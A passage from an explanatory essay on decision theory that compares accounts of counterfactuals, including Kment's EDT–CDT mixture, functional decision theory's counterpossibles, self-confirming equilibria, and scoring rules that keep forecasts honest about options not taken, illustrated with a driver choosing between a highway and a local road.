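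Ahmed's own bet is more complicated because it concerns a specific past state and the agent is only nearly certain of the laws. Two questions are then reasonable, one about the past and one about the laws, and they favour different options. Holding the answers to both fixed would rule out some of the options, so McNamara merges the two questions into the trivial question and again gets EDT's answer.

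The theory gives attractive verdicts, but they depend heavily on which questions are asked. Someone could ask whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem was right, and holding that answer fixed would favour taking one box. McNamara replies that this question calls for backtracking, and that agents in a genuine Newcomb problem believe they could make the prediction wrong. The reply is reasonable, but the theory can't further help a driver who doubts it, because the disagreement is about which facts her choice can affect.

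### Mixing EDT and CDT

Kment starts from the principle that an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature. If those facts rule out an option, she can't consistently hold them fixed and suppose that she takes it. So she should judge each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

The result is a mixture of the two theories:

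U(A) = w × (EDT's value for A) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A)

Here w is her credence that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that they allow A. She calculates EDT's value assuming they do determine it, and CDT's value assuming they don't. In the bet on P, w is 1, so the local road is worth 1 and the highway is worth −1.

The mixture can require the scientist to bet against a proposition she thinks is probably true. In one of Kment's examples, her credence is 0.6 that L is true and she is determined to deny it, 0.1 that L is true and she is determined to assert it, and 0.3 that L is false and she is free to do either. To judge asserting L, she sets aside the first possibility, which leaves 0.1 for L and 0.3 against it, so her chance of being right is one quarter. To judge denying L, she sets aside the second, which leaves 0.6 for L and 0.3 against it, so her chance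 of being right is one third. She should therefore deny L, although she thinks it 70 per cent likely. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but many causal decision theorists will see it as the mistake they were trying to avoid.

They will like the consequences for Newcomb's problem even less. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent reliable and you think the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty.

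| | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that nothing unaffected determines your choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Certain that unaffected facts determine your choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If w is the same for both options, taking one box is better once w is slightly above one in a thousand. Anyone who takes determinism at all seriously should therefore take only one box.

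The values also jump from the first row to the second when you become certain that the past determines your choice. If you think the past gives your choice a probability of 0.99, or even 0.9999, but doesn't determine it, the first row still applies. Kment replies that your credence that the box is full, given that the past allows you to take one box, jumps at the same point, from 0.5 to 0.99. That explains why the values jump, but someone who finds it implausible that so small a change in belief should matter so much may find the jump in credence just as odd.

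### Where the views part

| View | What stays the same if she takes the highway | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | the past, until shortly before the choice | the laws, briefly |
| Dorr | the laws and large-scale history | the microscopic past |
| Gallow | the past in one model, the laws in another | the inference that both stay the same |
| Williamson and Sandgren, with impossible worlds | the past and the laws | the requirement that the world be possible |
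| McNamara | the answer to the salient question | anything else that has to |
| Kment | every fact her choice doesn't affect | any case in which those facts rule out the highway |

On all of these views, the clear road backs "if she took the highway, she would arrive early". They all hold the traffic fixed, which doesn't require settling whether determinism is true. This doesn't change if the driver is unsure of the traffic, because EDT and CDT agree about such a driver, so Kment's mixture gives the same value for any w.

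The views also disagree about cases other than bets about the universe, such as the driver with the stopped clock. For her, the highway is worth 3 by CDT and about 9.5 by EDT, and the local road is worth 5. Her departure time is in the past and compatible with either road, so the views that keep it fixed imply, like CDT, that she should take the local road. Kment agrees if she is sure that nothing already determines her route, but agrees with EDT if she is sure that something does. If she is unsure, then on Kment's view she should take the highway when w, her credence that something already determines her route, is above about 0.31.

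## What does functional decision theory need to be true of outputs an algorithm never gives?

The accounts compared so far all begin by changing what the driver does, whereas functional decision theory begins by changing the output of the procedure she uses to decide. This makes no difference when she is alone on the road, so the case must include other cars.

Suppose the driver is one of a thousand people leaving the same suburb for the airport, and every car has the same route planner. The planner is a fixed program that reads the same traffic report in each car and displays "highway" or "local road", and every driver takes the road it displays. The highway is clear and would stay clear if only one car used it, but a thousand cars would jam it and everyone on it would miss their flights. The local road has room for them all. The planner displays "local road", and the driver arrives just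 in time, which is worth 5.

FDT evaluates the highway by what would have happened if the planner's answer had been "highway". The other cars run the same program on the same report, so it seems that all thousand would have got that answer, and she would have missed her flight. If her car alone had taken the highway, she would have been early, which is worth 10, but FDT does not evaluate the choice that way.

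### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call the link between the cars "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will show 7336 for the same sum, although no signal passes between them. The calculators probably share some history, but they don't need to. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

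Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris had shown something else, a scribe there who copies down whatever it shows would have written something else. Correlation alone isn't enough. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

FDT uses the same kind of model as CDT but intervenes on a different variable. Let F be the agent's decision algorithm and x its input. The value of option a is then

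EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

where "do" marks the intervention and o ranges over the possible outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes along with the output. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the output "one box" is therefore worth $990,000 and "both boxes" is worth $11,000.

A reliable prediction doesn't always depend on the algorithm. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because no output of her algorithm would change her eye colour.

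EDT and FDT give the same values in the standard Newcomb problem but differ elsewhere. In one of Levinstein and Soares's cases, a homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes to her only if either she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. She gets the letter. Under EDT she pays, because given the letter, paying means she has no termites. Under FDT she refuses, because whether she has termites doesn't depend on her algorithm.

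With a thousand planners, the output "highway" is worth 0 under FDT and "local road" is worth 5. CDT holds the other cars' routes fixed, so it values the highway at 10(1 − q), where q is the driver's credence that the other cars are on the highway. It therefore favours the highway when q is below 1/2.

### The output the planner can't give

The planner's program and this morning's report are both fixed, so the planner can give only one answer. Its output of "local road" for this report is a mathematical fact, like the result of a sum. A fault could make the screen in one car show "highway", but that car would then have failed to compute the planner's function, and the other 999 cars would be unaffected. FDT's recommendation depends on what would follow if the function itself had a different value. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent, such as this one, a counterpossible.

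On the standard nearest-worlds account, nothing can make a counterpossible false, because there are no possible worlds where its antecedent holds. These are therefore both true:

- If my algorithm output "highway" for this report, I would miss the flight.
- If my algorithm output "highway" for this report, I would catch the flight.

FDT needs the first conditional, which is sensible because a thousand cars would jam the road. But on the standard account, both it and its opposite are vacuously true.

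Not knowing which output is impossible doesn't help the driver. If the planner does output "highway", the nearest world where it does so is the actual one, so the counterfactual is true exactly when its consequent is. If the planner doesn't, the counterfactual is vacuously true. These are the truth conditions of the material conditional, so she gains nothing by moving from "if" to "would".

The result can be very bad advice. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that the planner will output "local road", and puts her credences in these counterfactuals into the Gibbard–Harper formula:

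| Outcome | Credence if the output were "highway" | Credence if the output were "local road" |
|---|---|---|
| Early (10) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Just in time (5) | 0.95 | 1 |
| Misses the flight (0) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Score | 14.25 | 5.5 |

"Highway" wins easily, although she is certain that it would make everyone miss their flights. It wins because she is confident that the planner won't output it. At the drawbridge the weights for the highway added up to 0, and here they add up to 2.9.

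The theory's proponents admit that they have no replacement for the standard account. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". According to Levinstein and Soares, FDT needs a full theory of counterlogicals and functional similarity to succeed, but "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity". Counterlogicals are counterfactuals whose antecedents contradict logic. Functional similarity matters because a predictor may run only a rough copy of the agent's algorithm, so FDT needs a way to determine how closely the copy's output follows the original's.

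Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. But those mathematicians don't yet know which supposition is impossible. Once someone proves the conjecture, supposing it false leads to a contradiction. A driver who has run the planner on today's report faces the same problem when supposing that it gives a different route.

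Yudkowsky and Soares's formula avoids the problem by taking the model's arrows as given. The calculation is easy once there is an arrow from the planner's output to each of the thousand cars, but someone has to justify those arrows. We can check whether an ordinary causal model's equations still hold in other situations, but there is no situation in which the planner's function has a different value for this report. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

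### Reasoning about impossible worlds

One response is to add impossible worlds to the possible ones, as Williamson and Sandgren did for the laws of nature. In the nearest impossible world where the planner outputs "highway", the road is as wide as it is in the actual world and the cars run the same program. All thousand cars take the highway, and the driver misses her flight. "I would catch the flight" is then false, so the two conditionals are no longer both true.

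Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that supposition works like this. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasons the same way, everything follows from a false supposition about her algorithm, including both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million.

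A defender of impossible worlds can reply that these worlds needn't contain everything that follows logically from what is true in them. But logic was the reason for thinking that the other 999 planners would also output "highway". If the nearest world can violate logic, it could be one where only her planner gives the new answer, since such a world arguably differs less from ours. Levinstein and Soares require all copies of an algorithm to move in "subjunctive lock-step". This is reasonable, but they have to add it to the account of which worlds are nearest, and this requirement alone settles the driver's question.

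Schwarz also worries that supposing an output the algorithm never gives breaks the rules of probability. A driver who supposes that the planner outputs "highway" is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the planner outputs "local road". She is then certain of arithmetic and also certain that something it entails is false. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's that assumes the rules of probability hold.

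Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, answers that this objection confuses two languages. A logician who rejects the classical rule that every statement is either true or has a true negation may have a credence below 1 in "A or not-A", which seems to break the rules of probability. But those rules apply to "or" and "not" as the theorist describing her uses them, and she uses these words differently. If we keep separate symbols for her "not" and ours, her credences can obey every rule of probability as stated in our language. Similarly, someone who supposes a contradiction can give it probability 1 in her own terms without giving probability 1 to anything we would call a contradiction.

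Kocurek builds on this to explain counterpossible reasoning. Someone who supposes something impossible tries out another interpretation of the words that state it. They look for combinations of an interpretation and a possible world that make the antecedent true, then check whether the consequent is also true there. This account doesn't require impossible worlds, and it suggests how people could know any counterpossibles, since they can already think about what their words might have meant.

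This account doesn't yet give the driver an answer, because she could reinterpret "the planner outputs 'highway'" so that it is true of all thousand cars or only of hers. Kocurek says that context picks out the reasonable interpretations, and accepts that in this sense the problem remains. Another of the accounts Kocurek lists extends causal models to mathematical facts, on the idea that some of these facts explain others. It has the same problem, because someone still has to decide which facts explain which.

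Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that her algorithm gives a different output for one problem should hold its outputs for other problems fixed. Suppose the driver will get a slightly different traffic report tomorrow. If the algorithm would also output "highway" tomorrow if it did so today, the driver may end up choosing today's route for the sake of tomorrow's.

### Supposing a different algorithm

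The impossible supposition may be avoidable. "If the mayor were under forty" can mean that the present mayor is younger, or that some younger person holds the office. According to Kocurek, "if my algorithm output 'highway'" is ambiguous in the same way. The supposition is impossible if "my algorithm" means the program the driver actually runs, but possible if it means whichever program she would be running, because she could have had another one.

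The two readings give the same results only if she is certain that she would still be running this program whatever its output was. Kocurek thinks few people could be certain of this, because they don't know what algorithm they follow. Exceptions might include someone who has had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist who is fully convinced of one theory. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more natural exception.

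Schwarz similarly proposes that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem" instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood. Such agents are possible even if they don't follow FDT. Schwarz finds that Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason for insisting that an FDT agent must keep following FDT in every situation she imagines.

This works well in Newcomb's problem if the agent supposes that she was already that kind of person when the predictor examined her, but it works badly for the thousand cars. If the driver had been the kind of person with a different planner, the other 999 cars would still have had the usual one, so the highway would have been clear and she would have been early. The possible supposition therefore gives her 10 for the highway, which is CDT's answer when the others stay on the local road.

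Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because a predictor models the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

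The driver could reason that her planner would have been different only if the manufacturer had installed a different one in every car. This restores the conclusion that there would be a jam, but it depends on the cars having a common origin. It wouldn't help with the human and alien calculators, which agree without having a common origin.

Schwarz would probably not regret losing this link. In a case called Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make their own life miserable. They also have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and even a miserable existence seems better than none. FDT therefore recommends having the child. Under Schwarz's alternative supposition, the father's choice needn't change, so this reason for having the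 child disappears. But it is hard to reject the link with a father who used the same algorithm while keeping the link with a thousand other cars, since both follow from the same idea.

### Forgetting the choice

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong proposes removing information until more than one choice is consistent with what remains. If the driver knows the planner's code and the traffic report, only one output is possible and she has nothing to decide. If she forgets the output and anything that would let her work it out, two consistent situations are left. In one, all the planners output "highway" and she gets 0. In the other, they all output "local road" and she gets 5. She hasn't had to imagine the same program giving a different output.

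The method also deals with the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that knows it always maximises its money can only take the $10. Leong has the agent forget this and remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. The agent can't construct the spurious proof, because it has forgotten the information about itself that the proof relied on.

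It is harder to say what to forget when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind when you see the million. If she is perfect and you see the million, taking one box is the only choice consistent with what you see. Leong suggests forgetting that the second box is full. You then compare taking one box and getting $1,000,000 with taking both and getting $1,000, so you should take one.

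Forgetting too much creates a new problem. Suppose that anyone who takes one box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while anyone who takes both can choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten everything about how it decides can't work out what taking one box is worth, because some agents who take one box may then choose $1,000 and others $2,000. Leong solves this by comparing whole policies. The best policy that starts with taking one box yields $1,002,000, and the best one that starts with taking both yields $10,001,000.

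The proposal gives no general rule for which information to remove. Leong describes the alternative as another function that gives the other output and is similar to the original in ways still to be stated. Leong also says that forgetting isn't needed when several choices are already consistent. But if the predictor with the transparent boxes makes one mistake in a million, both choices are consistent with seeing the full box. If you keep the fact that it is full, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. The possibility of one mistake in a million would therefore change the advice, unless there is some further reason to forget what you can see.

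### A different choice means different code

Jessica Taylor starts from a robot that learns its source code, takes an action, and later runs the code to confirm that it outputs that action. The robot still wants to say that it could have acted differently, but if it imagines the same code giving another result, it is imagining something impossible. Taylor's alternative to counterfactual nonrealism is "policy-dependent source code", the view that the robot would have had different code if it had acted differently. A policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to what it would do, and one program can't produce two different policies.

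On this view, every world the agent considers is consistent. A proof that its present code never takes the $10 is harmless, because an agent that took the $10 would have had different code. But the view requires reasoning backwards in time. If the robot had chosen differently, its programmers would have written something else, and something must have led them to do so. This gives the driver the link that the previous proposal lacked, because if her planner had output "highway", the manufacturer would presumably have written a different planner and put it in all thousand cars.

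Demski objects that a world with different code may also differ in ways unrelated to the choice. Suppose an agent has turned left many times and always received 10, while turning right is worth only 5. To evaluate turning right, it must imagine having code that turns right despite this experience. Perhaps such code is likely only in worlds where problems like this one are very rare, so that turning right there would probably bring 100. In that case, the agent turns right and gets 5.

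Taylor replied that if code built to maximise some quantity turns right when left is plainly better, it is less strange to conclude that the code doesn't maximise that quantity than to imagine that maximising it leads to the right. Demski accepted that this made the view more plausible but thought the problem remained. If a tenth of the worlds containing such exceptional code offered rewards far above any in the real one, the agent could keep going right because of those worlds, in a situation where it should easily learn to go left.

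A commenter suggested changing the code only enough to make it return the other action in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the view. It keeps the irrelevant differences small, but only by adding a rule about which differences to allow. Taylor also noted that code with a special exception might count as "stupid", and that a troll like the one under Demski's bridge could punish the agent for it.

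### Counterfactual mugging

An algorithm can also fail to give an output because it never receives the input. The planner will never see a report of snow on the highway in July, but there is still a fact about what it would display, just as 6288 + 1048 has an answer even if nobody types it in. Asking what the planner outputs for the July report involves no impossibility, but supposing that its output for a given report is different from what it is does involve one.

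Counterfactual mugging, the puzzle behind Demski's test for a real counterfactual, involves both questions. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

EDT and CDT both recommend refusing, because you know the coin landed tails and paying would only lose you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing had an expected value of zero. Under an updateless theory, you should pay because that policy was best before you saw the coin.

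For this to make sense, there has to be a fact about what you would have done on tails when the coin lands heads. Omega's prediction on heads is about an event that never happens. Without that fact, the prediction couldn't be right or wrong, and you couldn't earn the $10,000 for being someone who would have paid. An updateless theory gets the fact from the kind of function that passes Demski's test, since such a function has a value for "tails" whichever way the coin lands. This is plausible for a deterministic program. But if your answer on tails depended on a truly random event in your brain, then, as at the gate, no fact would settle what you would have answered, and Omega could at best predict the odds.

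That is also a difficulty for counterfactual nonrealism. Taylor acknowledges that the most natural kind of nonrealist agent updates on what it has seen and then considers material conditionals about its own action. If the coin lands tails, this agent refuses to pay. Yet before the toss it would have preferred to be an agent that pays, so its choices conflict with its plans.

Knowing what you would do on tails still isn't enough to decide what to do. If your algorithm outputs "refuse" on tails, then to evaluate paying you have to suppose it outputs "pay", which is impossible for that algorithm. So an updateless theory needs the fact about what you would do to make sense of Omega's prediction, and an account of the impossible supposition to compare policies.

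### Does the theory need a metaphysics?

FDT treats observations in a similar way. When Yudkowsky and Soares's agent sees that the transparent box is full, she asks what would follow if her algorithm's output for "full box" were different, without holding fixed that the box is full. In the situation she imagines, the box is probably empty. The same reasoning leads her to refuse a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage. If, 9 times in 10,000, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, a policy of refusing costs her $900 on average, and one of paying costs $1,000. She refuses even after she receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

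Schwarz objects that not being blackmailed is no longer one of her options. He also points out that the theory then evaluates an act by situations in which she never performs it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory doesn't require any particular view about free will or the metaphysics of possible worlds. They compare the imagined situations to notes on scratch paper that the agent uses to reach a decision. They add that CDT is no better off if determinism is true, since a deterministic agent can perform only one act and CDT has her imagine others.

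*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a post on LessWrong, disputes this. It considers an artificial agent that is blackmailed as soon as it exists, before it can commit to anything. The post gives three ways to make sense of the agent's refusal to pay. There may be other branches of reality, in which the refusal prevents the blackmail. The refusal may make the present situation impossible, so that something else happened all along. Or the agent may be an abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens in the physical world. The post's author is sympathetic to ideas of this kind but thinks FDT's defenders should state them openly. A companion series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, argues that the metaphysics is true, and that a much more ordinary theory of commitment already supports the practical advice.

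The post's answer to the comparison with CDT is that under ordinary theories, agents only imagine options they could make real by choosing them, and never have to imagine making their own present situation impossible. This is a good reply for blackmail and transparent boxes, where the agent already sees something that conflicts with what it imagines. It is weaker for the thousand cars, where the driver hasn't seen the other cars, and for the standard Newcomb problem, where the box is closed.

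Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that agents who follow it do better. But *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that comparing theories this way already involves a counterfactual about an agent whose behaviour is fixed, and that the choice of counterfactual affects which theory does better. Suppose a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, with a million dollars visible in the transparent box. Taking both boxes would then be better by $1,000. If we instead ask how the agent would have done with different programming from the start, taking one box is far better.

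Wei Dai comments on the post that his original account of updateless decision theory explicitly suggested taking seriously the idea that all mathematical structures exist. If every possible world exists, an agent can reasonably care about the branch where the coin landed heads. But suppose Omega instead uses a digit of π that neither it nor the agent has worked out, and asks for money if the digit is even. When it is, no possible branch has an odd digit there, and Dai says it seems to make no sense to think that impossible branches exist too.

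## How can predictions about untaken options be tested?

Even when the state of the road determines what would happen on the highway, the driver may never find out. Suppose an adviser tells her every morning that the highway carries a 90 per cent risk of missing her flight, and she always takes the local road as a result. The real risk is 10 per cent, so the highway is worth 9 to her and the local road only 5. But she never drives the highway, so nobody compares the forecast with what happens there. The adviser may have guessed, or may own a café on the local road and want her business, and in either case loses nothing by being wrong.

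### False beliefs that last

Game theorists have studied stable situations of this kind. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe games in which each player responds as well as possible to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs can still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes, and the players see nothing that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game. The driver with the cautious pair of conditionals is in the same position, except that she faces traffic instead of other players.

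Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions" and point out that some are much easier to correct than others. A government that wrongly thinks a bad policy is good will adopt it and see it fail, but one that wrongly thinks a good policy is bad won't adopt it and so will get no new evidence. Likewise, a driver who wrongly believed that the highway was always clear would take it and discover the mistake in the first jam.

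Their main example shows that a little evidence about the neglected option may not help. An international agency sets policy for two countries, which can either grant foreign investors a monopoly or make them compete. One unit of investment creates a total benefit of 3 under monopoly and 4 under competition. Both countries normally grant monopolies, and an investor puts one unit in each. But 10 per cent of the time, one government refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's economists therefore find that countries without a monopoly get 0, while those with one get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 on average. They recommend monopolies. But they have only seen one country refuse at a time. If both refused, the investor would still invest in both, and the benefit would be 4 in each.

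Enough experiments of the right kind can test predictions about untaken options. A patient player has a reason to experiment because she can later use what she learns, whereas an impatient one may keep a superstition forever. A driver who flies every week has more to gain from trying the highway once than a driver who is about to move away.

Players can also reason about moves they haven't seen. If the agency knew what the investor wanted, it could work out that the investor would accept a smaller profit rather than none. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine develop a stricter kind of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about each other's payoffs. A driver can similarly use a traffic report to reason about a route they haven't taken.

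### Why the adviser can lie for free

If the driver has to rely on the adviser, she can try to pay for accuracy. A scoring rule sets a forecaster's pay by comparing the forecast with what happens. The rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect to earn the most only by reporting exactly what they believe. One example is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

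This works well for tomorrow's weather, which the forecast doesn't affect. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using the same idea for decisions. In a decision market, traders forecast the results of each option, the decision maker takes the option that looks best, and the organisers cancel all bets on the others. But *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that cancelled bets have no financial effect on traders, so they can manipulate the forecasts for rejected options without losing money.

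*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that builds on an observation by Othman and Sandholm. A company will invest in either solar or wind, depending on which has the higher chance of making a profit according to a prediction market. The market forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market uses the quadratic score and pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns 0 because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for the correction. The trader can therefore profit by steering the company towards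 the option they think is worse.

No score can solve this if one option has no chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about that option. Any given report earns them both the same expected pay, so they have the same best report, and that report can't be honest for both. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decision maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen.

### Taking the other road one morning in ten

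Suppose the driver takes the road that looks better with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The adviser cares only about the score and knows that the highway's real risk is 10 per cent. An honest highway forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.82, while a false forecast of a 90 per cent risk has an expected score of −0.46. The local road is certain to get the driver there just in time, so its forecast scores 1. The honest forecast makes the highway look better than the local road, and the false one reverses that ranking.

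| How she chooses and pays | Adviser's expected pay if honest | Adviser's expected pay if lying |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the road that looks better | 0.82 | 1 |
| Takes the other road one morning in ten | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| The same, but divides each score by the chance of taking that road | 1.82 | 0.54 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the adviser can still lie to steer her towards the road with the easier forecast. The weighting in the last row removes this incentive. If the adviser lies, she takes the highway with probability p = 0.1 and multiplies the highway score by 1/p = 10. The adviser gets an average of −4.6 for that forecast on the one morning in ten when she takes the highway, and nothing for it on the other nine. The average over all mornings is −0.46, which is what the lie would have scored if she had driven the highway every morning. In general, p × (1/p) × the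 score equals the score, so the adviser gains nothing by changing p.

Chen and colleagues compare the driver to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant can give every question some chance of being marked and divide the score for the marked question by that chance.

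To keep advisers honest, the driver sometimes takes the worse road. With values of 9 and 5, she loses 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per morning on average. Reducing p to 0.01 would cut the loss to 0.04, but she would then have to multiply some scores by 100. An adviser who believed the highway carried a 90 per cent risk would get 98 on the rare morning when she took it and missed her flight, and lose 62 if she caught it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make payments highly variable and expose the decision maker to large losses in the worst case.

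The driver must also be willing to follow the random device's choice. When the device picks the highway, the adviser has just forecast that she will probably miss her flight by that route, so she has every reason to ignore the device. But if the adviser expects her to ignore it, the adviser loses the incentive to be honest.

### Ways to avoid the worse road

The simplest solution is to score a forecast about something the driver can observe whichever road she takes. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that compares a recommendation with an external outcome, whether or not the decision maker follows the advice. If sensors record jams on the highway, she can ask for the chance of a jam and score the answer every day. This works because her car doesn't affect the traffic. It wouldn't work at the drawbridge, which produces no result to score on days when she stays away.

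An adviser who owns a café has a further reason to lie. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate experts for losses from decisions they dislike, so the café owner would be paid for the customers lost when the driver takes the highway. Chen and colleagues point out that these rules are for forecasts of things the decision doesn't affect, such as the traffic.

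If the driver only wants to know which road to take, she can give the adviser a stake in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a decision maker who always follows the adviser's recommendation and sees only what happens next. It shows that a quadratic score would be a mistake here, because it rewards the adviser for recommending options with predictable results. The adviser would earn a perfect score of 1 for recommending a road that was certain to make her miss her flight. Instead, she should give or sell the adviser shares in her success. If a share pays a tenth of the value of her trip, recommending the highway earns the adviser 0.9 on average, and recommending the local road earns 0.5.

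The driver can also find out how good the adviser expects the trip to be by offering more shares at gradually rising prices. The adviser will buy until the price reaches the expected value of a share. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the driver can't reward accuracy about anything else, such as the probability of one particular outcome, without giving the adviser a reason to recommend the wrong road. She also learns little about the road she doesn't take. If the adviser wrongly believes that the highway is jammed, they will both profit modestly from the local road and neither will discover the mistake.

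*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition between advisers. Each adviser's pay is their own score minus the other's, and the driver picks one adviser at random and takes the road that this adviser rates higher. Suppose one adviser lies about the highway and the other is honest. On half the mornings she believes the liar and takes the local road, where both score 1 and the liar's pay is 0. On the other half she takes the highway, where the liar scores −0.46 and the honest adviser 0.82, so the liar's pay is −1.28. Lying therefore lowers the liar's pay by 0.64 on average. Steering her towards the road that is easier to predict doesn't help either, because it raises both scores equally. One application is training AI models, where developers can try only one of several proposed actions and don't want to reward a model for proposing whichever is easiest to predict.

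In some settings, experts' uncertainty about which option will be chosen can give them enough reason to be honest, even if the decision-maker doesn't randomise. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers a lender who asks people about possible borrowers and lends to those who seem most likely to repay. Because the people reporting don't know who will get a loan, any of their forecasts may be tested.

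An honest forecast can mislead the driver if she asks the wrong question. If she asks only for the chance of catching her flight, she hears 90 per cent for the highway and 100 per cent for the local road, so she takes the local road. She would have chosen the highway if she had asked separately about arriving early and arriving just in time. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) looks for ways to get experts to identify which distinctions matter. It also notes that a decision maker can't tell whether she missed something important about an option she didn't take.

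### Ideas that have to keep their promises

The driver may have no adviser, only several ideas of her own about the roads. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a standard for agents that make a long series of decisions and see only the reward of the option they take. The theory assigns no reward to the other options, so it doesn't require a fact about what reward they would have brought.

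In each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also makes its own choice and estimates what it will get. To count as rational, it has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the total shortfall in these tests grows without limit.

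The shortfall comes from the hypothesis's record. If M is the set of rounds in which the agent tests it, r is the reward and h is the promise, the record after T rounds is

Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds t in M up to T

Suppose the driver always takes the local road and estimates that her reward will be 5. One hypothesis predicts a reward of 8.9 for taking the highway. Because this is more than 5, she has to test the hypothesis repeatedly by taking the highway. These trips bring 9 on average, so the hypothesis's record improves by about 0.1 per test, and she can't keep rejecting it. Her estimate must eventually rise to at least 8.9. Since her estimates can't be too high on average, she must also receive that much, which she can do only by taking the highway. But if another hypothesis predicts 9.5 for the highway, its record gets worse by about 0.5 per test, and she can reject it.

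The argument requires the test mornings to be typical. If the driver could predict the bad mornings and tested the highway only on those, she would learn nothing about the others. The theory's guarantee for random rewards therefore assumes that the agent can't predict them any better than by guessing their average. Under that assumption, the driver at the original drawbridge learns to take the highway and gets 7 on average, although no fact settles what she would have got on the mornings she didn't take it.

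Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, up to its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that bidder's account and adds the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts 10 and earns 0 soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so even one that has failed gets further chances. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, and so does the average loss from following predictions that are too high.

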